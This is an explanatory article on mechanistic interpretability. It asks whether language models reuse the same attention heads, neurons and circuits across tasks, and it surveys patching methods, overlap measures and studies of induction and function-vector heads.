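# Do language models reuse the same internal mechanisms across different tasks?

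## What does it mean for a language model to reuse a mechanism?

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. After training, the same model can translate, add numbers, recall capital cities and complete computer code, all using a single set of weights, the numbers set during training. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies how such a network's internal workings produce its output. One of its open questions is how much different tasks rely on the same internal parts. A model reuses a part when that part is causally important for more than one task, whether or not it does the same job in each. Neuroscience has a similar idea, the theory of neural reuse, which holds that brain circuits established for one purpose take on new uses without losing the original one.

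Reuse matters to anyone who has to check or correct a model. An auditor who has worked out what a part does in one task might be able to apply the explanation to another, which would save a lot of work. But an engineer who changes that part to fix one behaviour might disrupt every other task that depends on it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) raises this concern about methods that correct a single stored fact by changing particular weight matrices. If those matrices support many tasks, the correction may affect other behaviours too. The work saved and the damage done both depend on which parts the tasks share and what those parts do in each task.

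### One prompt through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. Following a prompt through a transformer shows what a "part" of one can be. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" to show the inside of a model to people without a technical background. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. (Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four.) It then replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. After the last layer, it turns the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities. For this prompt, "Rome" gets the highest probability. To produce a longer answer, the model appends the new token to the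 text and runs again.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual picture of how a transformer computes. Each position has a running sum, called the residual stream, which starts as the token's vector. Every attention head and MLP block reads from this sum, computes something and adds the result back. These components pass information to one another through the stream, which does no computing itself. Whatever one layer adds stays available to every later layer unless another component cancels it.

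An attention head copies information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. In the example, a head at the final "of" might copy information about the building that earlier layers added at the position of "Colosseum". A multilayer perceptron (MLP) block transforms the information at each position separately. It consists of thousands of neurons, typically four times the number of dimensions in the residual stream, and each neuron computes a single number.

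A model's components, meaning whole attention heads and whole MLP blocks, are a coarse unit of analysis. The five models that Li and Subramani compare, each with at most about four billion parameters, have 234 to 1,188 components but 229,376 to 350,208 neurons. Two tasks can easily share a component and still rely on different neurons inside it.

A single neuron is often a poor unit of meaning. Many researchers think of a model's activations, the numbers it computes for a given input, as a mixture of features. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that stands for something recognisable. Word vectors, for instance, have a direction for gender, so "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen". A neuron is one direction among many, and in large language models few neurons seem to line up with a single feature.

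Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A network can store more features than it has neurons or dimensions if it gives them directions that are only nearly at right angles, which is called superposition. The researchers trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented only the two most important. When features were rarely active, it represented more of them, at oblique angles to one another. This causes interference, since one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours, but the interference stays low when features are rare because they seldom coincide.

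These were toy networks trained on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which findings carry over to real ones. But if superposition is common in language models, two tasks can depend on the same head or MLP block only because the different features they need are represented in the same place. Li and Subramani suggest this as one reason circuits overlap. To separate the features, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites the activations as a combination of many directions, only a few of which are active at a time.

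### Finding the parts that matter

A circuit is a small set of parts, with the connections between them, that is causally responsible for a model's behaviour on a task. "Task" has a narrow meaning here. For Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, it consists of pairs of inputs and a score. The clean input "The keys on the cabinet" calls for the verb "are", its corrupted twin "The key on the cabinet" calls for "is", and the score is the probability of "are" minus the probability of "is". To test a proposed circuit, they run the model on the clean input while every connection outside the circuit carries values from the corrupted run. If the model still prefers "are" about as strongly as before, the circuit is faithful. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, express this as a fraction:

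F = (c − b) / (a − b)

Here a is the full model's score on clean inputs, b is its score on corrupted inputs, and c is its score when only the circuit is intact. If a = 0.8, b = −0.6 and c = 0.6, then F = 1.2/1.4, or about 0.86, which is just above the 0.85 threshold that both papers use when they compare tasks.

Researchers find the parts that belong in a circuit by interfering with them. Ablation switches a part off, either by setting its output to zero or by replacing that output with its average over many inputs. If the model no longer answers "Rome" once the head that reads from "Colosseum" outputs only zeros, the model presumably needed that head. This is not certain, because later layers seldom receive an output of exactly zero, and the unusual input can lower performance, as can the loss of the part.

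Activation patching avoids most of that problem by replacing a part's activation with the one it has on a different input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes running a model on "The Louvre is in", saving its activations, and then running it on "The Colosseum is in" with one of the saved activations swapped in. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information about which landmark the prompt names. The patch changes only the information about the landmark, whereas ablation would have disturbed everything the part contributes, perhaps including the information that the sentence is in English.

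Putting a corrupted activation into a clean run shows whether a part is necessary, while putting a clean activation into a corrupted run shows whether it is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there turns the combination into "Prize". Corrupting either one removes the answer. In a corrupted run, restoring the neuron's output brings the answer back, but restoring the head's output does not, because the neuron also needs "Peace". Real models also have backup heads, which do little until a researcher ablates an important head and then make up for part of the loss, so the ablated head looks less important than it was. Any list of the parts that two tasks share therefore depends on how researchers tested those parts.

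Patching also takes time, since each part needs its own run of the model. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 that is tiny by present standards, already has 32,491 connections between its components. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. It multiplies the change in a part's activation by the gradient of the score, which is the rate at which the score responds to a small change in that activation:

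estimated effect = (activation on the corrupted input − activation on the clean input) × gradient

If an activation is higher by 2 on the corrupted input, and the score falls by 0.3 for each unit of increase, the estimated change in the score is −0.6. Computing these estimates for the whole model takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The estimate is wrong when the gradient is near zero at the clean input but a larger change would affect the score, so Hanna and colleagues average the gradient over several points between the two inputs. The larger comparisons of circuits across tasks, including that of Li and Subramani, use approximations of this kind.

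Other tools work with directions in the activations rather than components. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from a model's activations, such as whether the building in the prompt is in Italy. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Lincroft and colleagues distinguish more generally between techniques that only read a model's state and techniques that intervene on it.

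Steering is an intervention that adds a direction to a model's activations while it runs, in order to change its behaviour. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B prompts that list a few facts and ask whether a particular one is true. They computed the average difference in activations between prompts that ask about the second fact and prompts that ask about the first. When they added this difference at an early layer while the models processed a prompt about the first fact, the models reported on the second fact instead.

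### Same part, same job, same algorithm

Saying that two tasks "share a mechanism" may mean that both use the same part of the model, that the part does the same job in both, or that both tasks follow the same algorithm. Each claim needs its own evidence.

The easiest form of reuse to show is a model using the same part for two tasks. The evidence is an ablation or a patch that lowers performance on both tasks, compared with a control, because removing any parts reduces a model's capacity somewhat. Li and Subramani compare the damage from ablating a circuit with that from ablating a random set of parts of the same number and type, and count only the excess.

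The claim that the part does the same job is much stronger. Suppose a head copies a person's name in one task and a colour in another. Whether that is one job or two depends on the description, since "copies whatever the prompt asks for" covers both. Researchers therefore have to specify what the part takes in, what it adds to the residual stream and how later parts respond, and compare these across the tasks. They may not match. In Mohapatra and Bassett's steering experiment, the same heads responded to different facts once the added direction had switched the task, and *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) reports components that support the answer in one task and oppose it in another.

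An algorithm is a series of steps with intermediate results, and a network's correct answers do not reveal which algorithm it follows. Sun and Toneva (2026) show this in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, using the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They hand-coded six transformers. Four sort the list and check the result, while the other two count to find duplicates. They generated a hundred variants of each design, and all 600 models got at least 96% of cases right.

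The standard way to tell such procedures apart is causal abstraction. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), a network implements an algorithm if interventions on the network have the same effects as the matching interventions on the algorithm. For example, to test the hypothesis that a network adds three numbers by first adding the first two, researchers can run the network on 1 + 2 + 3 and on 4 + 5 + 6. In the algorithm, replacing the first sum's intermediate result, 3, with the second's, 9, gives 9 + 3 = 12. If patching the corresponding activation from the second run into the first also makes the network output 12, the hypothesis has passed one test. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) uses the share of tests passed, called the interchange intervention accuracy, as a graded measure of fit.

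A model would count as using the same algorithm for two tasks only if one hypothesis about that algorithm passed testing on both. Even then, some doubt would remain because, as Sun and Toneva note from earlier work, several algorithms can fit one circuit and several circuits can carry out one algorithm.

Two tasks can follow the same algorithm without sharing any parts, since a model might hold copies of a procedure in different layers. They can also share most of their parts but no procedure. Li and Subramani raise this second possibility as an objection to several earlier studies that took shared components as evidence of a shared algorithm, including a comparison of two tasks in GPT-2 Medium by Merullo and colleagues. A component may appear in both tasks' circuits simply because every task needs it.

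### Measuring overlap

The most common measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, which some papers call intersection over union:

J(A, B) = number of parts in both circuits / number of parts in either circuit

The index is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with nothing in common. If the circuits for two tasks contain 30 attention heads each and share 20 of them, they contain 40 different heads in total, so the index is 20/40 = 0.5.

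Whether 0.5 is a lot depends on what chance would give. If someone drew both sets of 30 at random, each head in one set would have a probability of 30/384 of being in the other, and the expected number of shared heads would be 30 × 30/384, about 2.3. That corresponds to an index of 2.3/57.7, or about 0.04. The exact probability of sharing k heads follows the hypergeometric distribution, which Hanna and colleagues use for this purpose:

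p(k) = C(30, k) × C(354, 30 − k) / C(384, 30)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The standard deviation in this example is about 1.4 heads, so 20 shared heads are far more than chance would produce.

Suppose instead that the two circuits contain 256 heads each. Two random sets of that size share about 171 of the roughly 341 heads they cover together, so the index is again 0.5. That value is very strong evidence of common structure for the small circuits but no evidence for the large ones. A Jaccard index is nearly impossible to interpret without the sizes of the circuits or the chance level that follows from them.

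Overlap above chance is still weak evidence of reuse. The calculation assumes that every part is equally likely to end up in a circuit, and Hanna and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that the result depends on this assumption. Nearly all the pairs of tasks in that study passed the test. If a model needs certain heads and MLP blocks to process any text, those parts will appear in every circuit and raise every overlap above chance. A comparison with a third task that has no evident relation to the other two is more informative. If one of the 30-head circuits also shares 18 heads with the circuit for, say, adding two-digit numbers, then the 20 heads shared by the original pair are little evidence of a special relationship between those two tasks.

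The specificity gap, which Li and Subramani introduce, builds this comparison into an ablation experiment. Write D(A, B) for the drop in accuracy on task A after ablating the circuit of task B. Then

gap(A) = D(A, A) − average of D(A, B) over all the other tasks B

Suppose that ablating the circuit for addition lowers a model's accuracy on addition by 60 percentage points, and that ablating each of the circuits for five other tasks lowers it by 55 points on average. The gap is only 5 points, so addition depends almost as heavily on the other tasks' circuits as on its own. A gap of 50 points would mean that the addition circuit contains something that addition needs and most of the other circuits lack.

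Cross-task faithfulness turns the experiment round and leaves only one circuit intact. It is a measure of how well the circuit for task A can perform task B on its own, and its formula is the fraction F from above with all three scores measured on task B:

F(A→B) = (score with only A's circuit intact − corrupted score) / (full score − corrupted score)

The Jaccard index counts a marginal head and an indispensable one equally, while faithfulness, measured by running one task's circuit on another task, gives more weight to the parts that matter most for the answer. Across nine tasks in GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found that the two measures agree fairly well overall, with a correlation of 0.86, but differ more where overlap is moderate. For example, the circuit for naming a category ("diamonds, and other" calls for "gems") and the circuit for naming a capital's country ("Tirana, the capital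 of" calls for "Albania") have a Jaccard index of 0.58, counted in components. The category circuit reaches a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reaches only 0.2 on the category task.

A single index cannot express this asymmetry, which probably arises because the category circuit is much larger and so is more likely to contain what another task needs. A high score also does not prove that the circuit includes everything relevant to the other task, because a circuit can score well when it happens to leave out parts that work against the right answer.

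## Can one circuit serve two different tasks?

Early circuit studies each explained a single task, which led to the objection that if a model has a separate circuit for every task, the whole collection is no easier to understand than the model itself. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) looked for a circuit that serves more than one task in GPT-2 Medium, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 384 attention heads. They first confirmed that this model has a circuit that Wang and colleagues had found a year earlier in the smaller GPT-2 small. Then they checked whether the model also uses that circuit for a task with quite different wording.

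### Names and colours

The original task is indirect object identification. Given "Matthew and Robert had fun at the school. Robert gave a ring to", the model should continue with "Matthew". GPT-2 Medium gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in all 1,000 test prompts. In the second task, Colored Objects, the model sees one solved example and then a new question. For example, it might have to give the colour of the pencil after reading a list of a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter. The model always named one of the three listed colours, but it was right only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

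Merullo and colleagues traced both circuits with path patching, a form of activation patching that isolates one route through the model. They replaced a head's activation with its activation on a different prompt, let the change reach only a chosen later part of the model, and held the other heads at their original values. They first found the heads with the largest direct effect on the output, then the heads that affect those heads, and so on backwards through the model.

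The circuit for names has three steps:

1. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads respond to the second "Robert" because the name has occurred before. (An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to what came next, which is useful in many tasks.)
2. Inhibition heads carry this information to the last position in the prompt, where it makes later heads attend less to "Robert".
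3. Mover heads attend to the names and raise the score of whichever name they attend to. With little attention left on "Robert", they mostly copy "Matthew".

GPT-2 Medium also has a negative mover head, which attends to "Robert" and directly lowers that name's score. It has a larger effect on this task than any other head.

The circuit for colours begins and ends in much the same way. Duplicate-token and induction heads respond to the "pencil" in the question because the list already contains a pencil, and mover heads copy a colour to the output. In the middle, the model uses three content gatherer heads instead of inhibition heads. They carry information about the object in the question to the last position, which directs the mover heads towards the right answer, whereas the inhibition heads in the name task direct them away from the wrong one. When the researchers stopped the content gatherer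 heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, which is close to guessing. Doing the same to random heads from those layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

The two circuits together contain 32 distinct heads and share 25 of them. Three inhibition heads and the negative mover head belong only to the name circuit, and three content gatherer heads belong only to the colour circuit. The Jaccard index is therefore 25/32, or 0.78. Two random sets of this size would share about two heads.

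This number depends on the researchers' cut-off for including heads in a circuit. After identifying the heads that mattered for both tasks, they set the cut-off at the top 2% of heads at each stage of path patching, the smallest share that included those heads. They acknowledge that the field has no well-defined criterion for including a part in a circuit and that they have no exact way to quantify overlap. Their count also leaves out the MLP blocks.

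They also didn't choose the second task at random. They already knew Colored Objects from earlier work and had noticed that it seemed to need a similar strategy of picking one item from a list of candidates. The 78% therefore shows that two tasks can share this much, but it is little evidence of how much they usually share.

### Repairing one task with the other's circuit

Two tasks can use the same heads without those heads working together in the same way. Merullo and colleagues tested this with a second experiment on the inhibition heads, which the colour circuit had seemed to lack. These heads are active in the colour task, but they attend to right and wrong colours alike, as well as to the answer to the solved example, so they contribute mostly noise. If they can do the same job as in the name task, then directing their attention to the wrong colours should make the mover heads avoid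 those colours.

The researchers forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to split their attention evenly between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Accuracy rose to 81.5% when they changed only the inhibition heads and to 78.1% when they changed only the negative mover head.

The rise in accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had to know the right answer to direct the heads. The negative mover head lowers the score of whatever it attends to, and any head that does this will improve accuracy if someone points it at the wrong answers. The changes in the mover heads are stronger evidence, since the researchers did not alter those heads directly. After the intervention, the mover heads' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, and their attention to the right colour rose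 by 2.7%. Their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. Among all the heads outside the intervention, those that had affected the output most beforehand tended to gain most, with a rank correlation of 0.69.

The name circuit predicts all of these changes. Two tasks could share many heads for unrelated reasons, or because the model needs those heads to process any text, but neither explanation predicts this effect on the mover heads. The experiment showed that a connection between two groups of heads, which researchers had found in one task, also works in another. That is decent evidence, which overlap alone could not provide, that these heads can do the same job in both tasks.

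The unmodified model evidently does not use the connection well for colours. Merullo and colleagues speculate that the information arrives too late. The content gatherer heads are in layers 11 to 13 and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13, so the model may not yet have identified the object the question is about when the inhibition heads run.

### Where the overlap ends

Other tasks have much less in common with these two. In the greater-than task, the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" calls for a number above 32. Merullo and colleagues found 18 components in GPT-2 Medium's circuit for this task, and MLP blocks do most of the numerical comparison. Three of the 18 are also in the name circuit and four are in the colour circuit. All but one of these are induction heads, which match the repeated "17". The circuit for naming a country's capital has 16 components,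 including four mover heads that are also in both the name and colour circuits. These overlaps are shares of a single circuit's components, so the corresponding Jaccard indices would be lower.

Overlap between the original two tasks also shrinks in larger models. The researchers compared the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the output in each task. The two lists share five heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Even in GPT-2 XL, four of the ten heads for names act as mover heads in both tasks, and a fifth acts as a negative mover head in both. A larger model has more ways to produce the same result, so two tasks may rely on different heads of the same type. This analysis covers only the last step of each circuit, but it suggests that a description of what mover heads do may apply to a new task even if that task relies on different heads.

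Tasks can also share a mechanism even when the lists of attention heads found for them differ. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) examines contextual entrainment, the tendency of a model to favour words that have already appeared in its prompt. Searches on different relations return different sets of heads, but these sets repeatedly have some heads in common, and the effect of those shared heads transfers from one family of relations to another.

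### Counting, months and string edits

If circuits are easiest to reuse when tasks need similar steps, reuse should be clear in tasks with the same underlying structure. Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, compared three of these tasks in GPT-2 small: continuing a series of numerals, number words or months. In a typical prompt, three people were born in February, March and April, and the model has to supply the month for a fourth. The score measures how much more strongly the model predicts the next item than the last one given. Lan and colleagues removed components one at a time, as long as the remaining ones kept at least 80% of the full model's score.

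All three circuits contain the same chain of heads. A head in layer 4 responds to neighbouring members of a series, a head in layer 7 passes this information to the last position, and a head in layer 9 attends to the most recent member and promotes its successor. The MLP block in layer 9 then seems to be mainly responsible for producing the next item. Removing any one of the three heads lowers the score by 28% to 73%, depending on the head and the task.

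The researchers also ran each circuit on every task, with all other components ablated, and included the name circuit from GPT-2 small as a comparison. The scores are percentages of what the full model achieves:

| Circuit | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 81% | 48% | 114% |
| Number words | 87% | 81% | 104% |
| Months | 44% | 32% | 80% |
| Indirect object | −7% | −16% | −9% |

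The name circuit fails on all three series, so it is not the case that any circuit would do. But the other three are far from interchangeable. The numerals circuit is almost a subset of the number-words circuit, which is probably why the number-words circuit can handle numerals, while the months circuit does poorly on both kinds of number. (A score above 100% is possible because a circuit can leave out heads that work against the right answer.)

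The head in layer 9 also behaves somewhat differently with months. When Lan and colleagues gave it a numeral or number word, it promoted the next one in about 90% of cases. When they gave it a month, it did not promote the next month, but in 31% of cases it promoted the next ordinal, such as "third" for "February". The head may be tracking position in a series, which other parts of the model then turn into the name of a month.

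The same study found heads with similar roles in Llama-2-7B, a larger model from Meta, and tested whether they matter for arithmetic. Ablating the 80 to 90 heads in any one of the series circuits made the model fail on 92% to 100% of two-digit additions and subtractions. Ablating 100 random heads made it fail on 33% of the additions and 20% of the subtractions. However, the difference may arise partly because the series circuits include heads that the model needs for many other tasks, since even the greater-than and name circuits in GPT-2 Medium share three components. Ablating only the three most important heads is less open to this objection, and it made the model fail on 37% of word problems about months, such as which month comes nine months after April, compared with 13% for three random heads.

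If circuits were self-contained modules, it should also be possible to combine them. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, tested this in a 58-million-parameter model they had trained only to edit strings. The model can perform ten operations, including copying a string, reversing it, swapping its first and last symbols, repeating the whole string and "echoing" the last symbol. Each unit in their circuits is a single number in the output of an attention or MLP module, which is much smaller than a head. For each operation, they trained a mask to keep as few units as possible while preserving the model's output. The resulting circuits keep 13% to 39% of the units.

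The overlap between two circuits poorly predicted whether one could do the other's task. The circuits for reversing and swapping overlap with a Jaccard index of 0.42, against about 0.09 expected by chance, yet the reverse circuit solves only 1% of swap problems. The circuits for repeating and copying have a lower index, 0.27, but the repeat circuit solves 90% of copy problems. The copy circuit solves no repeat problems, even though repeating a string is just copying it twice.

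Merging two circuits can produce a new behaviour but damage one of the original skills. Alone, the repeat circuit solves 6% of echo problems and the reverse circuit solves none, but a circuit containing the units of both solves 78%. However, the merged circuit solves only 10% of reverse problems, compared with 96% for the reverse circuit alone. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that adding units shifts the activations towards those of some other operation the full model has learned. The circuits therefore do not behave like modules that keep their function when combined.

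### One task, different prompts

Reuse across tasks is of limited value to an auditor if a circuit stops working when the wording changes within one task. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the name circuit in GPT-2 small by adding a short sentence to the prompts that mentions the recipient again. Both names then occur twice, so a circuit that suppresses repeated names should be unable to choose between them. The model still preferred the right name about 89% of the time.

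When run alone, the original circuit favoured the right name by a margin of 2.7, compared with 2.1 for the full model, but this advantage was an artefact of the test. Running a circuit alone means replacing everything outside it with average values. In the original circuit, only the second mention of the giver connects to the duplicate-token heads, so the test removed any sign that the recipient's name was also repeated. Without that information, the circuit suppressed the giver's name.

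Nainani and colleagues then looked for the circuit the model uses on these prompts. It contains all 26 heads of the original circuit and adds ten connections to the original 110, so 92% of its connections come from the original. When the prompt mentions the recipient a third time, 85% do. The search started from the original circuit, which favours a high overlap, but it also covered the model's other heads and found no strong candidates among them. The model therefore reuses the original heads on the new prompts, but the simple account of what they compute no longer holds. Part of the missing explanation seems to be an early head that favours whichever name comes first.

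Other studies find that less of the mechanism carries over between prompts. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that two styles of prompting for the same task share, on average, 73% of one type of head, the lexical task heads.

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) tested a bigger change, from artificial symbols to ordinary language, in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*. They gave Pythia-410M, a small open model, long rows of the letters B and C in varying proportions and measured how the proportions changed its preference for "yes" over "no". They selected eight heads that account for much of this shift. They then ablated the same eight heads on a task in which sixteen short reports describe something as, say, open or closed, and the model has to answer whether more reports support one state than the other. The wording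 is balanced so that counting the word "open" does not help.

Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points from an initial 77%, compared with 0.8 points for random heads from the same layers and 15.2 points for eight heads selected on the reports. In a larger set of tests, the drop was 7.4 points in the same model, 8.6 in Pythia-1B and 4.9 in GPT-2. The heads found with symbolic prompts therefore matter for the language task. But both tasks end in "yes" or "no", and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the heads may help to produce that answer rather than weigh evidence. Their results give some reason to suspect this. When the answer words were changed to "cat" and "dog", heads selected with the previous pair removed only 38% of the effect of the letter counts, whereas newly selected heads removed 64%.

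Comparing connections instead of heads shows more variation within a task. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, divided addition into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each operand. For each subtask, Sun ranked the more than 79,000 connections in Google's Gemma-2-2B by how much each one matters, and compared the rankings. Grouping subtasks whose rankings correlate at 0.6 or more gives roughly five families. Problems with the longer number first form one family and problems with the longer number second form another, even though the order doesn't change the sum. The model's accuracy also differs with order. When adding a six-digit number and a two-digit number, it gets 70% of problems right if the six-digit number comes first and 47% if it comes second.

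The number of families depends on the threshold, and at 0.4 all 64 subtasks fall into one family. So the model seems to have a common core for addition, along with parts that vary by subtask. The link with accuracy is only a correlation, since Sun did not change the circuits to see whether accuracy would change too. But a similar pattern appeared in Phi-1.5, a Microsoft model, on logical expressions containing only "not", "True" and "False". Adding parentheses to these expressions doesn't change their meaning, but it changed the model's circuit and lowered its performance by 40%.

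The largest test of this kind compares individual neurons. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the same 2,000 arithmetic problems in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. For each format, they used attribution patching to select the 1% of MLP neurons that mattered most. The average Jaccard index with the digit circuit was 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian. All three are well above the roughly 0.005 expected by chance, but even the English value means that only about a quarter of the neurons in one circuit are also in the other.

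Accuracy follows the same order, with medians of 87% for digits, 36% for English, 18% for Spanish and 7% for Italian. Models with more overlap between digits and English also did better in English, with a correlation of 0.75. On individual problems, models almost always answered wrong when they used the digit circuit weakly. Strong use made a right answer more likely but didn't guarantee it. de Varda and colleagues checked this by patching the digit circuit's activations. In 35 of 38 combinations of model and language, the patch had more effect on problems the model solved than on those it failed.

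The overlap is low partly because the models often fail, so the circuits for Spanish and Italian come mostly from wrong answers. It is also low because it is measured in units much smaller than heads, so these figures are compatible with the complete overlap in heads that Nainani and colleagues found.

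## Which building blocks turn up in many tasks?

GPT-2 Medium's circuits for names, colours and years all contain induction heads, although comparing years has little in common with the other two tasks. A head that does something general, such as continuing a repeated pattern, may be useful in almost any task. Researchers have described several such mechanisms, but the evidence that they matter in many tasks is uneven, because some of it comes from interventions and some only from observing which parts of the model are active.

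### Induction heads

Where an attention head attends depends on two kinds of vector. The head computes a query at the current position and a key at every position so far, and attends most to the positions whose keys best match the query:

attention to position i ∝ exp(q · kᵢ / √d)

Here q is the query, kᵢ is the key at position i, and d is the number of dimensions in each vector.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, explains induction with the sequence A B C A B, in which each letter stands for a token. The obvious continuation is C, which followed B the first time. Two heads in different layers produce this prediction:

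1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer copies information about each token to the next position. The position of C now contains the information that B came before it.
2. At the final B, the induction head computes a query that matches any key containing the information "B came before". Only the position of C has such a key, so the head attends there.
3. The induction head copies C to the final position, which raises the score of C as the next token.

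The procedure is the same for any tokens, so one attention head can help continue a surname, a line of code or a repeated sentence.

Elhage and colleagues first described this mechanism in 2021, in models with two layers and no MLP blocks. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that it might account for most in-context learning in models of any size. They defined in-context learning as predicting later tokens better than earlier ones, and measured it by comparing a model's prediction error at the 500th token of a text with its error at the 50th.

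They studied 34 transformers over the course of training. In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning improved sharply at an early point in training, just as induction heads formed. One-layer models did not show this improvement, presumably because the mechanism needs heads in two different layers. To test this explanation, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key could also include the key of the previous token:

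new kᵢ = s · kᵢ + (1 − s) · kᵢ₋₁

The model learns a value of s between 0 and 1 for each head. This change makes the previous-token head unnecessary, so a single layer is enough for induction. One-layer models then showed the improvement too, and deeper models showed it earlier in training.

Ablation gave the strongest evidence. When the researchers removed the induction heads from small models without MLP blocks, almost all in-context learning disappeared. In-context learning also fell in small models with MLP blocks, but the researchers considered this only suggestive evidence that induction was the main mechanism. They did not ablate heads in their largest models, so the evidence for those was mainly correlational.

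"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" describes examples from a model with 13 billion parameters. One induction head that copies random sequences also seems to help with translation. When a text gives the same sentence in English, French and German, the head attends to the earlier word that matches the next word of the translation. Another induction head handles lists in which each label depends on a pair of categories. "June grape" and "January kiwi" are both a month and a fruit, so they get a 1, while "blue pear" is a color and a fruit, so it gets a 3. About 65% of the head's attention goes to earlier lines with the same pair of categories. These examples make it plausible that one head serves several tasks, but the evidence consists of attention patterns and estimated contributions to the output. The researchers did not ablate the heads to see whether translation suffered.

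Later ablations confirm that somewhat larger models also rely on induction heads to handle repeated patterns. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial sequences. A model with 3 billion parameters became much less accurate but stayed above chance. Removing random heads had little effect. Copying also depends on MLP blocks. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tested eight small open models and found that ablating the MLP block in the same layer as the strongest induction head harmed copying about as much as ablating the head, or more. In the smallest model, Pythia-70M, ablating the MLP block lowered the copying score by 2.16, compared with 1.41 for the head.

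### Heads that represent the task

In-context learning often refers instead to a model picking up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", a model should answer "small". Simple induction is not enough here, because "big" has not occurred before, so there is nothing to copy.

Todd and colleagues proposed another mechanism in 2024. Certain attention heads produce a compact representation of the task, called a function vector. Adding this vector to the model's activations can make the model do the task without any examples. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) used the same method to find these heads for *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* For each task, they averaged a head's output over many prompts with correct examples. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompts no longer demonstrated the task, and replaced the head's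 output with the average from the correct prompts:

function-vector score = P(right answer, with the average inserted) − P(right answer, without it)

A high score means that the head's output carries information about the task rather than about one particular example.

Yin and Steinhardt compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They selected the function-vector heads on 26 tasks and ablated them on 19 others, so the experiment directly tests reuse. Few-shot accuracy fell substantially, and the effect was larger in bigger models. This is good causal evidence that some heads matter for a wide range of tasks, but an average over 19 tasks doesn't show that a head does the same job in each.

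Ablating induction heads had much less effect than ablating function-vector heads. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score had no heads in common, and in the other five the overlap was only 5% to 15%. But function-vector heads usually had higher induction scores than other heads, so ablating the strongest induction heads also removed some heads that represent tasks. When Yin and Steinhardt kept the top function-vector heads intact, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters did about as little damage as removing random heads.

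Most of the apparent disagreement with Olsson and colleagues comes from the two meanings of in-context learning. In models with more than 345 million parameters, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads for the difference in error between early and late tokens. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same division in three models with 3 billion parameters, where ablating function-vector heads does more harm to learning from examples and ablating induction heads does more harm to the use of long contexts. Models that gained layers during training or run some layers repeatedly rely more on induction heads than the standard model does.

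The two mechanisms may have a common origin. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads appeared after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads and gradually lost that behaviour, but Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction. They speculate that induction makes the more complex function-vector mechanism easier to learn, but they have not tested this by preventing induction heads from forming. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes related "symbolic induction heads", which help models continue abstract patterns. The outputs of these heads resemble function vectors.

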